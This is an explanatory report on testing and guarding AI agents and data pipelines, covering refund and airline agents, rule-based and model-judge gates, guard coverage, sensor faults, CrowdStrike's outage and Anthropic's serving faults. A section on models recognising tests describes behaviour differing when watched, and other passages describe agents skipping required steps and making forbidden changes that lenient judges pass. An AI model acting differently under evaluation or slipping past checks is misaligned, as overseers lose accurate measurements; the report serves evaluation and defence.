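An agent has more chances to skip a step in a long session. Kang and colleagues studied 40 telephone-support tasks, each run four times, in which the agent had to identify the customer, diagnose the fault before changing anything, get consent, and confirm that the repair worked. Two of the researchers wrote the list of required steps for each task.

In the runs that ended with the right result, the agent without any guard carried out 86.4% of the required steps, but it carried out every required step in only 35.4% of those runs. Small failure rates compound over several steps. Seven independent steps, each with an 86.4% chance of success, would all succeed about 36% of the time. Across all 160 runs, the agent reached the right result by the right procedure in 28, or 17.5%.

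A refund agent could similarly pay the correct amount to someone whose identity it never checked. A score based only on the final state of the database would count that run as a success.

### Rules that conflict

Some failures start in the specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, taken from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Strong disagreement among models on these scenarios was linked to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, such as contradictions and gaps.

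Suppose the shop's instruction sets a 30-day limit on refunds but also tells the agent to correct the shop's mistakes. A customer writes on day 31 because the box contained the wrong shoes. One model gives a refund and another refuses, and the instruction supports either choice. More training would only make the agent's choice more consistent. Someone at the shop has to decide which rule takes priority, so this kind of test is useful for validating a specification before measuring adherence to it.

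### Models that recognise a test

These measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real customers. A model might recognise the test, because the scenario looks staged or because its training data included a description of the test. Suppose the refund agent recognises 40% of test conversations and never breaks a rule in them, but breaks a rule in 2% of all other conversations. The measured violation rate will be 1.2%, while the rate with real customers will be 2%. Adding more test conversations of the same kind would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

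Anthropic reports investigating evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, in Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this later model said it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the tool was wrong. Counting such remarks also misses any suspicion that a model does not state.

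GovAI warns that as models become more aware of their situation, testers may find it harder to elicit the behaviour they are looking for. These reports are better at measuring whether models recognise a test than how that recognition affects their behaviour, so a tester can't use them to correct a violation rate for this effect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores "particularly high" on adherence to its constitution, but the score would be more informative alongside a reliable figure for how often the model mistook the audit for real use.

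Testers can choose models that cannot have read about the test, though a model could still detect signs that the scenario is a test. Anthropic, for example, ran a series of training experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before the company published the scenarios. Testers can also re-enact real incidents, and operators can monitor agents in live use.

### Rules in code and model judges

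A filtering layer for a software agent can be a rule in code, a second language model that acts as a judge, or both. Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay €80 to a customer who paid €100 for an order and has already received €30 back.

A rule in code looks up the order, adds €80 to €30, and compares the total with €100. It blocks the payment and returns the reason, after which the agent might propose €70. The rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. However, it can only use facts in the database, and no field records whether the customer wanted a refund or an exchange.

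A model judge receives the conversation, the policy and the proposed payment, and predicts whether the policy allows the payment. It can interpret what the customer wrote, but its prediction can be wrong, and depends on which parts of the conversation it receives and whether the customer told the truth.

Reddy and colleagues included a task in which the customer gives false details to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs with a check that read the booking record, and in at most 1 of 16 without it. The agent knew the policy but believed the customer, so a better instruction would not have helped.

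Someone also has to write the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system in which a language model wrote the rules and missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. Of the 21 agent products the paper examines, 15 ask a person to approve some actions as they come up. People who see dozens of these requests in a session tend to approve them without reading them.

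### Two studies of gates with different results

Software agent researchers often call the filtering layer a gate. Reddy and colleagues reported in July 2026 that simple gates raised task success on tau2-bench. In November 2026, Im reported in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that gates had no significant effect on the same benchmark.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the decision | Rules in code | A language model |
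| What it reads | The proposed change and the current database | A shortened copy of the conversation |
| What a refusal does | Stops the change and gives the agent a reason | Stops the change in only one of three gated set-ups |
| Tasks | 50 airline tasks, with 8 shop tasks for comparison | 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks |
| Main measures | Tasks completed correctly | Forbidden changes, and whether a change happened when one was due |
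| Result | Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% | No significant effect |

In the airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the unguarded agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. They wrote four gates, which cover cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records the agent has not yet read. With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 runs, up from 74. When the team repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

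Blocking an action can raise the success rate because the agent should refuse many of these requests, and a run fails if it makes the forbidden change. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% in the 26 tasks where a gate intervened at least once. The 5-point rise in the other 24 tasks could be chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs from 8% to 26%.

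In 43 of 250 runs, a newer model, gpt-5.2, still proposed changes that the gates blocked. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this gain is less certain because the team did not repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 percentage points.

Im ran two OpenAI models from April 2025 on 90 tasks, three times each, under four conditions, for a total of 2,160 runs. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of runs. In the first gated condition, a verifier model recorded its objections but every change went ahead. In the next, the agent could revise its proposal twice before the last version went ahead. Only the strictest condition could block a change and hand the case to a person. Im found no significant difference between the strictest condition and no gates after correcting for eight comparisons.

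Records of individual runs suggest that this happened because the verifier received a shortened copy of the conversation. In one shop task, the agent proposed a permitted change to an order and the verifier refused it five times, mostly on the ground that nothing in the conversation confirmed the order's status. The database had returned the status at character 950 of its reply, but the verifier received only the first 800 characters of each message. A rule in code that looked up the order would have found the status. In another run, the shortened copy left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Replies from the shop's database exceeded 800 characters 59.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the airline.

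Im did not repair the verifier and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the result this defect explains. For the larger model on shop tasks, the gates turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes. This difference is in the expected direction, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two studies agree on shop tasks. The shop's tools already block many forbidden changes, so there is little for a gate to prevent. Im found forbidden changes in only 0.8% of ungated shop runs, compared with 19.3% of ungated airline runs. When Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight shop tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop is within chance, and much of it came from a programming error in one gate.

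Im has too little data on airline tasks to rule out a moderate benefit from the gates. With the smaller model, 11 matched pairs of runs had a forbidden change only without the gates, and 4 had one only with them. With the larger model, there were 9 of each. The experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt that a correct rule with current data can stop forbidden changes, but it is a good reason to test a gate separately before relying on it.

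The July result also has weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the same policy that governs the test tasks, and did not test them on other tasks in that setting. Each refusal includes an explanation of what was wrong, which may account for part of the gain. The agent can still fail after a refusal, as it did all five times in one task where the same gate kept blocking it.

### Comparing rules and judges on the same tasks

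*Think Before You Act* tested the two parts of a gate separately and together. Code checks facts in the database, and a model estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question about the conversation is "yes". The gate acts on the model's answer only when that probability is 5% or less. With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, the success rate was 50% without a gate, 57.1% with the model's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Each figure comes from one run per task, and the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks.

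To test whether the gate helps only by making the agent think again, the team flagged every change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. Success stayed at 50%. With a different agent, gpt-oss-120b, flagging every change raised success over three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the real gate did, so the gate may have helped that agent only by making it think again.

In Kang and colleagues' airline experiment, rules in code did worse than a model judge. The rules were a published set that others had generated from the policy. With them, the agent correctly refused forbidden requests in 96.9% of runs, up from 86.5% without them, but it completed permitted changes in only 21.2%, down from 43.3%. With a model judge that read the whole conversation, the rates were 100% and 44.2%.

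The quality of the rules seems to matter more than the choice between code and a model. Reddy and colleagues checked each gate separately. The cancellation gate blocked 161 changes, all of them wrong. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were changes the task required. Overall success still rose, so the baggage gate's fault was not visible in the total. A shop could find such a gate by having a person review a sample of refused refunds every week.

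A check on the final change comes too late for steps the agent has already skipped. On the telephone-support tasks, agents got the right result by the right procedure in 17.5% of runs with no guard and 13.1% with a judge that examined only proposed changes. With Kang and colleagues' own system, which follows the conversation from the start and tells the agent which step is due next, the share was 56.2%. However, an agent that ignores the system's advice can still make a forbidden change on a second attempt.

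Changing the simulated customer can also change the result. *Think Before You Act* reports that its gate raised success for all eight agents on the telephone tasks, by an average of 16.9 points over three runs, when GPT-4.1 played the customer. When another model played the customer, the gain disappeared, with success changing by −1.8 points (confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). The policy and the tasks were unchanged, so a gate that passes its tests with one group of users may need testing again with another.

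### When the scorers disagree

Live services lack the answer key that benchmarks have, so companies often have a model judge read the transcripts to assess their agents. Im tested whether a model judge gives the same results as an answer key by scoring all 2,160 runs in several ways. One was a simple rule check, with no language model, that compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change.

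| Comparison | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Model judge, asked twice | 98.2% |
| Model judge and rule check | 78.2% |
| Benchmark's own scoring and rule check | 76.1% |
| Benchmark's own scoring and model judge | 56.2% |

The judge's verdicts were highly repeatable but usually lenient. Of the 1,007 runs that failed the benchmark's own scoring, it passed 929. To find out which scorer was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any scorer's verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, all of which the judge had passed. A polite conversation that ends smoothly looks like good service, even if the agent has cancelled a booking it should have left alone.

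Giving the judge the policy made no difference to those 11 runs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy it passed none, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the people had marked as fully correct. Simply replacing the judge with a stronger model therefore isn't a safe remedy.

The rule check caught all 11 runs in which the agent changed something when the task called for no change. This is unsurprising, because the check uses the answer key to determine whether a task calls for a change. It cannot detect errors such as a refund of the wrong amount. In 25 of the labelled runs, it accepted an expected change that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. The check is still practical because it needs very little information. A shop could specify for each type of request whether a payment should follow, and flag every payment that doesn't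 fit.

Compliance with the policy was the hardest thing to judge. The two people judging it agreed on 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after meeting to settle the criteria. None of the automatic scorers did better than marking every run as compliant, which would have been right about 69% of the time. A high score from a model judge is weak evidence of compliance unless people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

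### Harmless changes that trigger a block

Data can change after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. While the refund agent composes its reply, a colleague might add a note to the order, which is harmless, or pay the refund, which makes a second payment improper. A good check blocks the agent's payment only if the colleague has already paid the refund.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several rules for this on a real database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting a user access. They timed a harmful or harmless change to arrive just before the agent's action took effect. Three of the rules behaved like this after harmless changes:

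| Rule | Valid actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Block if the record the agent read has changed | 80% |
| Block if the facts that permit the action no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three let through an unsafe action under the conditions the rules were written to cover. The 80% figure depends on the test's mix of harmless changes, since that rule blocks an action only when the change touches the record itself. In a shop where staff constantly add notes to orders, the rule would block many proper refunds.

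The most precise rule checks only the facts that someone thought to list, so it missed all five hazards that the team added outside that list. A rule that blocks actions after any change to the record needs no list, but it blocks them whether the change is a note or a payment.

A check that ran as a separate step before the action gave no protection when the harmful change arrived between the check and the action. In that case, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. The database has to test the condition and carry out the action in one operation. When the check relied on the record's version number as supplied by the agent, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when it used the number that the surrounding software had stored as the agent read the record.

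### How many actions reach a check

Both tau2-bench gate studies placed gates around every tool that could change the database, so their results assume complete action coverage. Deployed systems may have less coverage, and in *guardscope* (November 2026), Toyoda, Leung and U set out to measure the gap.

They listed 15 kinds of path from an agent's decision to its effect, and eight set-ups, one with no check and seven with checks in different places. For each combination, they worked out from the design whether the check would examine the action. A basic gateway, which stands between the agent and its remote tools, checks one of the 15 paths. A check inside the agent software covers five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13, but it detects only low-level events such as the opening of a file. It could not apply a rule like "no refund above €200 without approval",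 because those events don't show which tool the agent is using or what the request means. Most of the products they classified, largely from documentation, use the placements that cover fewer paths.

The team then measured real products. A program replayed the same 15 actions in each set-up, without a language model, so that every check faced identical behaviour. A separate sensor recorded in the kernel what the computer did. Without this record, the only evidence of coverage would have been the log of the product under test. The program compared the two and classified each action as checked, unchecked, or prevented by some other barrier.

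Before each measurement, the program tested that the check was ready by attempting an action that the policy forbids. It started measuring only if the check refused the action and the refusal appeared in the log. Without this test, a check that was still starting up or had loaded the wrong policy would look like one with poor coverage. The shop could run a similar test after every software update by having the agent attempt a €101 refund on a €100 test order.

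The measurements matched the design analysis for the kinds of action in the script. Only one set-up ran on both agent programs, and its counts were the same on each. But the 15 scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis remains untested. The list of paths, which people and AI models drew up together, may also be incomplete.

A set-up with a gateway and a check inside the agent software examined 7 of the 15 actions. A kernel-level product also examined 7. It could have examined many more from its position in the kernel, but it did not monitor every kind of event available to it. The two sets of actions did not overlap, so both systems together would have examined 14, although the team did not test that combination. The script's mix of actions does not match that of any real agent, so 7 out of 15 is not an estimate of the share of actions that would be examined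 in real use.

A check may wrongly allow an improper action that reaches it, so the share of improper actions it stops is the share that reach it multiplied by the share of those it blocks. If 80% of improper refunds reach a check and it blocks 90% of those, it stops 72% of all improper refunds. Perfecting the check's rules would raise that to 80%. Stopping more would require sending more of the agent's actions through the check.

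## Reliability of the data and algorithms behind the decisions

A check can apply its rule correctly to every action and still decide wrongly because its data is wrong. Suppose the shop's payment provider starts sending order totals in cents instead of euros. A €100 order then reaches the refund check as 10,000. If the agent proposes a €150 refund on that order, the check compares 150 with 10,000 and approves it. No manager reviews the refund because it is below €200.

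The fault is in the data pipeline, the chain that collects, moves, transforms and delivers the data. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, sort pipeline failures into six classes: poor data quality, format changes, changes at the source, infrastructure faults, scheduling faults and problems in the model's workflow. They note that the symptom usually appears several steps after the cause. An engineer investigating the €150 refund would probably start with the refund check, even though the check itself has no fault.

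### One altitude reading from sensor to filter

The delivery drone's height reading can go wrong at every step between the sensor and the safety filter, and each failure needs its own check.

The drone's barometer measures air pressure, which software converts to height. Near sea level, pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of climb. If the weather lowers the pressure by half a hectopascal during a flight, the software reports a height about 4 metres too great. A range test that rejects heights outside 0 to 120 metres won't catch this constant offset, called a bias, because a drone at 10 metres would be reported at about 14, which is within the range. A second barometer would have the same error. The drone needs either a current pressure reading from the ground or a sensor that works differently, such as a laser rangefinder.

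The reading then travels by cable to the flight computer. If the cable works loose, readings stop arriving, which is called a dropout. The effect depends on how the receiving program fills the gap. If it repeats the last value, a descending drone appears to hover. Engineers can detect dropouts by counting missing readings and looking for values that stop changing. A working barometer's readings always fluctuate a little, so 20 identical readings in a row suggest a fault.

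Readings can also arrive late. If the drone is descending at 5 metres per second, a reading that is 0.4 seconds old overstates its height by 2 metres. Suppose the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared and receives a new command every tenth of a second, as before. It falls 0.5 metres before the next command takes effect and 4.17 metres while braking. With a margin of half a metre, the filter starts braking when the reported height is 15.17 metres. The drone's actual height is then 13.17 metres, so it stops descending at 8.5 metres, which is 1.5 metres below its limit.

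The matching check is a freshness limit, which rejects readings older than a set age. If the half-metre margin has to cover only the delay, the limit at 5 metres per second is 0.5/5, or 0.1 seconds. Software can also correct a late reading by subtracting the height lost since the measurement. Both methods need the time of measurement. If the flight computer instead stamps each reading on arrival, one that spent 0.4 seconds in a queue will look new.

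A repair can change the unit or format of a sensor's data. Suppose the replacement sensor reports feet and the software expects metres. A drone 5 metres above the ground then reports 16.4, so the filter does not brake. A schema test compares each message with a written description of its fields, including their types and units, and catches the change if the message states its unit. If the message contains only a number, engineers need a physical test, such as lifting the drone 3 metres and checking whether the reported height rises by 3 or by 9.8.

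Next, a fusion program combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. Suppose the barometer reads 14.2 metres, the satellite receiver 10.1 and the rangefinder 10.0. Their average is 11.4 metres, but their median is 10.1, so redundancy helps more if the program can disregard an outlier. With only two sensors, the program could detect a disagreement but not identify which sensor was wrong. Sensors can also disagree when all of them work. Above a 6-metre roof, a rangefinder may read 4 metres while the barometer reads 10 metres above the launch pad, and both are correct. The program is faulty if it treats these as measurements of the same height.

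The last failure is a mismatch between how data is processed in training and in live operation. To train the flight controller, engineers might smooth each recorded height by averaging it with the two readings before and the two after. In flight, the later readings don't exist yet, so the live program averages the latest five, and the result lags by two readings. At ten readings a second, the lag is 0.2 seconds, or one metre of height during a climb or descent at 5 metres per second. Engineers can find the mismatch by running one recorded flight through both programs and comparing the outputs value by value. Comparing only the flight's average height would miss it, because the errors during climbs and descents largely cancel out.

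A lineage record lists the sensor, program versions and settings that produced each value. The record doesn't prevent any of these failures, but once engineers discover the sensor that reports feet, they can look up which flights used it.

### Fault-injection experiments

To find out which data failures cause accidents, engineers introduce them deliberately, a method called fault injection. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated car that has to cross a one-way street. Five vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 kilometres per hour, and the car's control program predicts the gaps between them and adjusts the car's speed to reach one. The team corrupted the information about these vehicles just before it reached the control program, so the method works without a model of any particular camera or detector.

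Roughly 1 in 100 of the 8,695 simulations with only ordinary sensor error ended in a collision. In the 9,661 simulations with one of six added errors switched on, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high.

| Added error | Collision odds compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 times |
| All vehicles within a blind region are missing | 4.92 times |
| Positions are rotated, as if a camera pointed the wrong way | 2.52 times |
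| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 times (may be chance) |

The figure for late information combines two results. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, while a delay of about 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. A vehicle at 54 kilometres per hour travels 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the longer one. As with the overweight quadrotor in Kushwaha and Biron's study, testing only the smaller change would have missed the problem.

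The ranking also depends on this particular crossing, and a different layout or control program could change it. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times normal, but rotating them to the left had no detectable effect. Hiding the third vehicle, or inventing one in its place, reduced collisions.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the car's average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres with error injection switched on. This result is harder to accept because the distance fell by 1.62 metres even where the error had only a 1% chance of occurring, almost as much as at 50%. In half of those 1% conditions, the program made one random draw per run, so about 99 runs in 100 contained no added error. Switching on the injection program may have changed the simulation in some other way, such as its timing. The collision results look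 sounder because the odds of a collision did not rise at 1% or 5% and reached 8.53 times normal at 50%.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) compared the effects of processor faults during perception, planning and control. They ran driving software on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, connected it to a simulator (hardware-in-the-loop testing), and flipped one, three or five bits in the processor during one of these stages. Faults in control reduced mission success the most and faults in perception the least. They explain that control faults affect the vehicle's movements directly.

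Perception errors can still cause harm. The next camera image may correct the effect of a flipped bit, but the errors in the crossing experiment were introduced after perception had finished, and some lasted for the whole run. Perception also usually takes far more computation than control, so random hardware faults may affect it more often. The experiment measured the harm done by a given number of faults, not how many faults each stage would have in use.

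The result matters for safety filters because they come near the end of the chain. A filter can catch bad commands from any earlier stage, but no later stage checks the filter's own calculations.

The same data fault can be much more harmful in one task than in another. In the hand-prepared tests that FaultGene used as a reference, the software completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres when it lost 1% of camera frames, but only 55% when it lost 10%. For the same increase in lost frames, its success rate when following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94%. A limit on lost frames that is adequate for following may therefore be too loose for overtaking.

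FaultGene is a language model that Yuan and Kurdahi trained to write such tests. They estimate that it cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. Its tests kept the order of the three driving tasks, but at 10% frame loss they gave a success rate of 62% for overtaking instead of 55%. The tests are therefore more useful for finding weak spots than for estimating how often the system will fail.

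### Hardening a model or detecting the fault

Engineers can train a model to tolerate bad readings, or they can detect and replace them. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on models that estimate one quantity from other measurements, such as heart rate from a wristband or tyre temperature from driving data. The tests used nine datasets and ten sensor faults, including bias, drift, noise and a stuck reading, and corrupted one input channel at a time.

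In at least one setting, each of the nine models did worse than a predictor that always gives the training average. The most accurate model on clean data was the most fragile, with an average error under faults about 2.1 times its clean error. The ratio for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was about 1.3. Accuracy in normal conditions is therefore a poor guide to which model will best handle a broken sensor.

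Three training methods made one of the fragile models more robust, lowering its ratio from 1.72 to between 1.25 and 1.48, but all three also made it less accurate on clean data.

The best result came from detecting the faulty channel and replacing its values with the channel's training average. With this method, one hardened model, trained with randomly chosen channels blanked out, had an error only about 3% above its error on clean data. But the test assumed a reliable fault detector, and many faults are hard to detect because the corrupted values stay within the normal range.

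Replacing a lost reading with an average also suits only some uses. If the drone's average height in training was 60 metres, a filter that received 60 in place of the lost reading would let the drone descend to the ground. When the filter loses its only trustworthy height reading, a safer response is to hand over to a fallback controller that does not need a height reading.

### What machine-learning teams monitor

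Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners to find out how teams discover data faults. The participants worked in banking, financial technology, e-commerce and industrial technology, so their systems are more like the shop's than the drone's. In six of the seven groups, data integrity problems were the main kind of failure.

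| What the team records | Focus groups |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 of 7 |
| Statistics on inputs as they reach the model, such as the share of missing values | 5 of 7 |
| Statistics on the source data | 2 of 7 |
| Permitted ranges for inputs, such as a customer's age | 2 of 7 |
| A graph that traces data from source to model | 2 of 7 |
| How recently a table of inputs was updated | 1 of 7 |

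Most teams therefore monitor predictions more closely than the earlier steps of the pipeline. This is convenient because faults in many of those steps eventually affect the predictions. But a change in predictions doesn't reveal which step failed, or whether customers have started to behave differently. Some faults also change the predictions too little for anyone to notice. One participant described a data filter that wrongly excluded a quarter of the records for a few months before the team discovered it.

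Tracing a fault took a lot of manual work. One team spent about two weeks tracing an increase in false alarms to a configuration change at the data source. The team recorded configuration versions, but no software compared the date of the change with the date the predictions shifted. Gaps were common where one team's part of the pipeline met another's. In the shop, the payment provider might test that it sends valid numbers and the agent's developers might test the refund rule, while nobody tests that both use the same unit.

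Adding more checks also produces more false alarms. To limit these, one team treated a shift as important only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values and the distribution of predictions. This makes alarms more credible, but it can miss a fault that affects only one signal. For example, recording a height in feet by mistake doesn't increase the number of missing values.

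Leest and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not inspect dashboards or incident records. Teams may have more checks than they mentioned, or may use the checks less consistently than they said.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A check that always runs can still pass faulty data if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the data. This happened at CrowdStrike, which sends new detection rules as data files to its security software, part of which runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) confirms that one such file, released on 19 July 2024, caused a widespread outage.

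CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a difference of one input:

1. A definition file stated that rules of a certain type could use 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. The test rules, and the first rules released to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never tried to read the missing input.
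3. On 19 July, a new rule asked for a specific value in that field.
4. The company's validator compared the rule with the definition file, which promised 21 inputs, and passed it.
5. The software tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of its list, and crashed the computer.

The validator confirmed that the rule matched its description, but nobody had confirmed that the description matched the software. The earlier successful releases did not use the 21st input, so any number of releases like them would have failed to reveal the fault.

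The company has since changed its build process to count the inputs and its software to stop reading at the end of the list. Tests now use a specific value in every field, and each new rule has to run in a test environment before release. The company then releases new rules to successively larger groups of computers, pausing between groups to check for crashes. About 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July, but a staged release could have limited the outage to a small group of computers.

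CrowdStrike stresses that the rules were configuration data, not code. Its outage is a good reason to treat data updates as cautiously as code updates. A drone operator could have a similar failure if a new map used a field for temporary height limits that earlier maps had left empty. Loading each new map into the real flight software on one test drone would reveal more than checking the file against its format specification.

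### Validating an algorithm

Reliable decisions need both correct data and a suitable program to process it. A validated algorithm is one that evidence has shown to be fit for a stated use under stated conditions. The standard definition of reliability also includes conditions. Lin and Zhang (2025) quote it in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* as the ability to "perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period of time". An algorithm is therefore validated only for particular uses and conditions. For example, the program that estimates the drone's height might be valid for one drone model and not for another.

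For that program, the validation record could look like this:

| Item | Example for the height estimator |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Supply the height above the launch pad to the safety filter |
| Input range | Descent up to 5 metres per second, wind up to 10 metres per second, readings at most 0.1 seconds old |
| Reference data | Flights during which a separate instrument on the ground measured the true height |
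| Acceptance limit | No overestimate above 0.5 metres in any of 300 flights |
| Version control | Exact versions of the code, settings, sensor model and sensor software |
| Revalidation | Required after a change to any of these versions or to the input range |

The acceptance limit should be based on the decision that uses the result. An overestimate is dangerous because it makes the filter brake late, while an underestimate only makes it brake early. A limit on the average error would weight both errors equally and let them cancel out, so an estimator that is 2 metres too high half the time and 2 metres too low the other half would have an average error of zero.

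The reference data must be independent of the algorithm. If engineers used the drone's own barometer as the reference, a weather-related bias would affect the estimate and the reference equally, and the test would not detect it. They also need to test the estimator on flights that they did not use to tune it. If 300 such flights show no excessive overestimate, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that these overestimates occur in at most about 1% of flights.

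After a change, engineers can run the stored sensor recordings through the old and new versions of the software and compare the results. This takes little effort and catches many programming errors. If the sensor itself has changed, new flights are also necessary, because the recordings contain the old sensor's errors.

The refund check is easier to validate because people can work out the right answer for each test case. They can test refunds just below, at and above the limit, orders with earlier refunds, missing totals and totals in the wrong unit. For a learned component, such as a network that recognises a clear landing spot in a camera image, no one can list all the relevant cases, so the evidence depends much more on which images the engineers collected and how accurately people labelled them.

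### Assurance for code and for training data

Conventional software assurance focuses on requirements and code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, with stricter demands for more critical software. ISO 26262 serves a similar purpose for electronic systems in road vehicles.

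These methods still suit the refund check or a simple fallback controller, but they are of little use for checking a neural network. No particular line of code or number in the network implements the requirement to recognise a pedestrian. Measuring code coverage doesn't help much either. A typical network runs the same operations on every image, so a single image can exercise nearly all of its code. What the network learns depends on its training data, so that data needs its own requirements.

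ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers these requirements. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which is not yet a full international standard. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats existing standards as high-level guidance and proposes measurable requirements for each dataset that developers can trace back to a safety requirement. For example, if a car must detect pedestrians at night in the rain, developers could set a minimum number of different pedestrians in such images and a maximum rate of labelling errors.

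| | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| What developers trace to a requirement | Code and tests | Training data, test data and measured performance |
| What coverage means | The tests exercise the code | The data includes the conditions of use |
| A typical hidden fault | A branch of code that no test has run | A situation that is rare or mislabelled in the data |
| What counts as a change | New code or settings | These, plus new data, labels or training |

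Aviation has moved in the same direction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning describes "learning assurance", which adds objectives for data and training to the usual ones for software. The guidance is not binding, unlike the standards for conventional parts. Using a monitor and a fallback controller to constrain the learned component, as in ASTM's standard, makes the system less dependent on its training data. It doesn't make the system less dependent on the height reading, because the monitor uses that reading too.

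Data requirements are hard to reconcile with how companies now develop driving software. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers find errors made on the road, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again. By early 2026, Tesla's flywheel had taken in data from more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Each round may correct known errors, but it also produces a new algorithm that needs revalidation. If developers use the same test images every time, they will gradually tune the model to those images, and the test results will become less informative about how it performs on the road.

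### Anthropic's serving faults

Even a validated model can behave differently when the computers that run it change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in the quality of its Claude models' responses in August and September 2025 entirely to faults in the company's infrastructure.

From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected more than others because the system tended to send their follow-up requests to the same wrong server. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

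In another fault, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong in the response. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

The third fault was in the selection of the next word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the serving software picks from the most probable ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find them. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. An earlier workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug, which began to affect users when engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on, so the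 same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups did not detect the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Benchmark results can hide a routing fault. Suppose a model fails 10% of benchmark tasks and misrouted requests fail twice as often. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%, while chance alone commonly moves the result of a 1,000-task benchmark by about one percentage point. Even with 16% misrouted, the rate would be only 11.6%, and the increase could easily go undetected in a single run. Comparing results by server would make the fault much clearer,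 because the misconfigured servers would have a failure rate of 20%.

Anthropic replaced the approximate selection method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. A later case confirms that it matters where a system is tested. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another decline to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface developers use to access the models directly. A shop that tested its model through that interface but ran its refund agent on one of the affected products could have had perfect test results while its customers received worse answers.

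## Monitoring during operation

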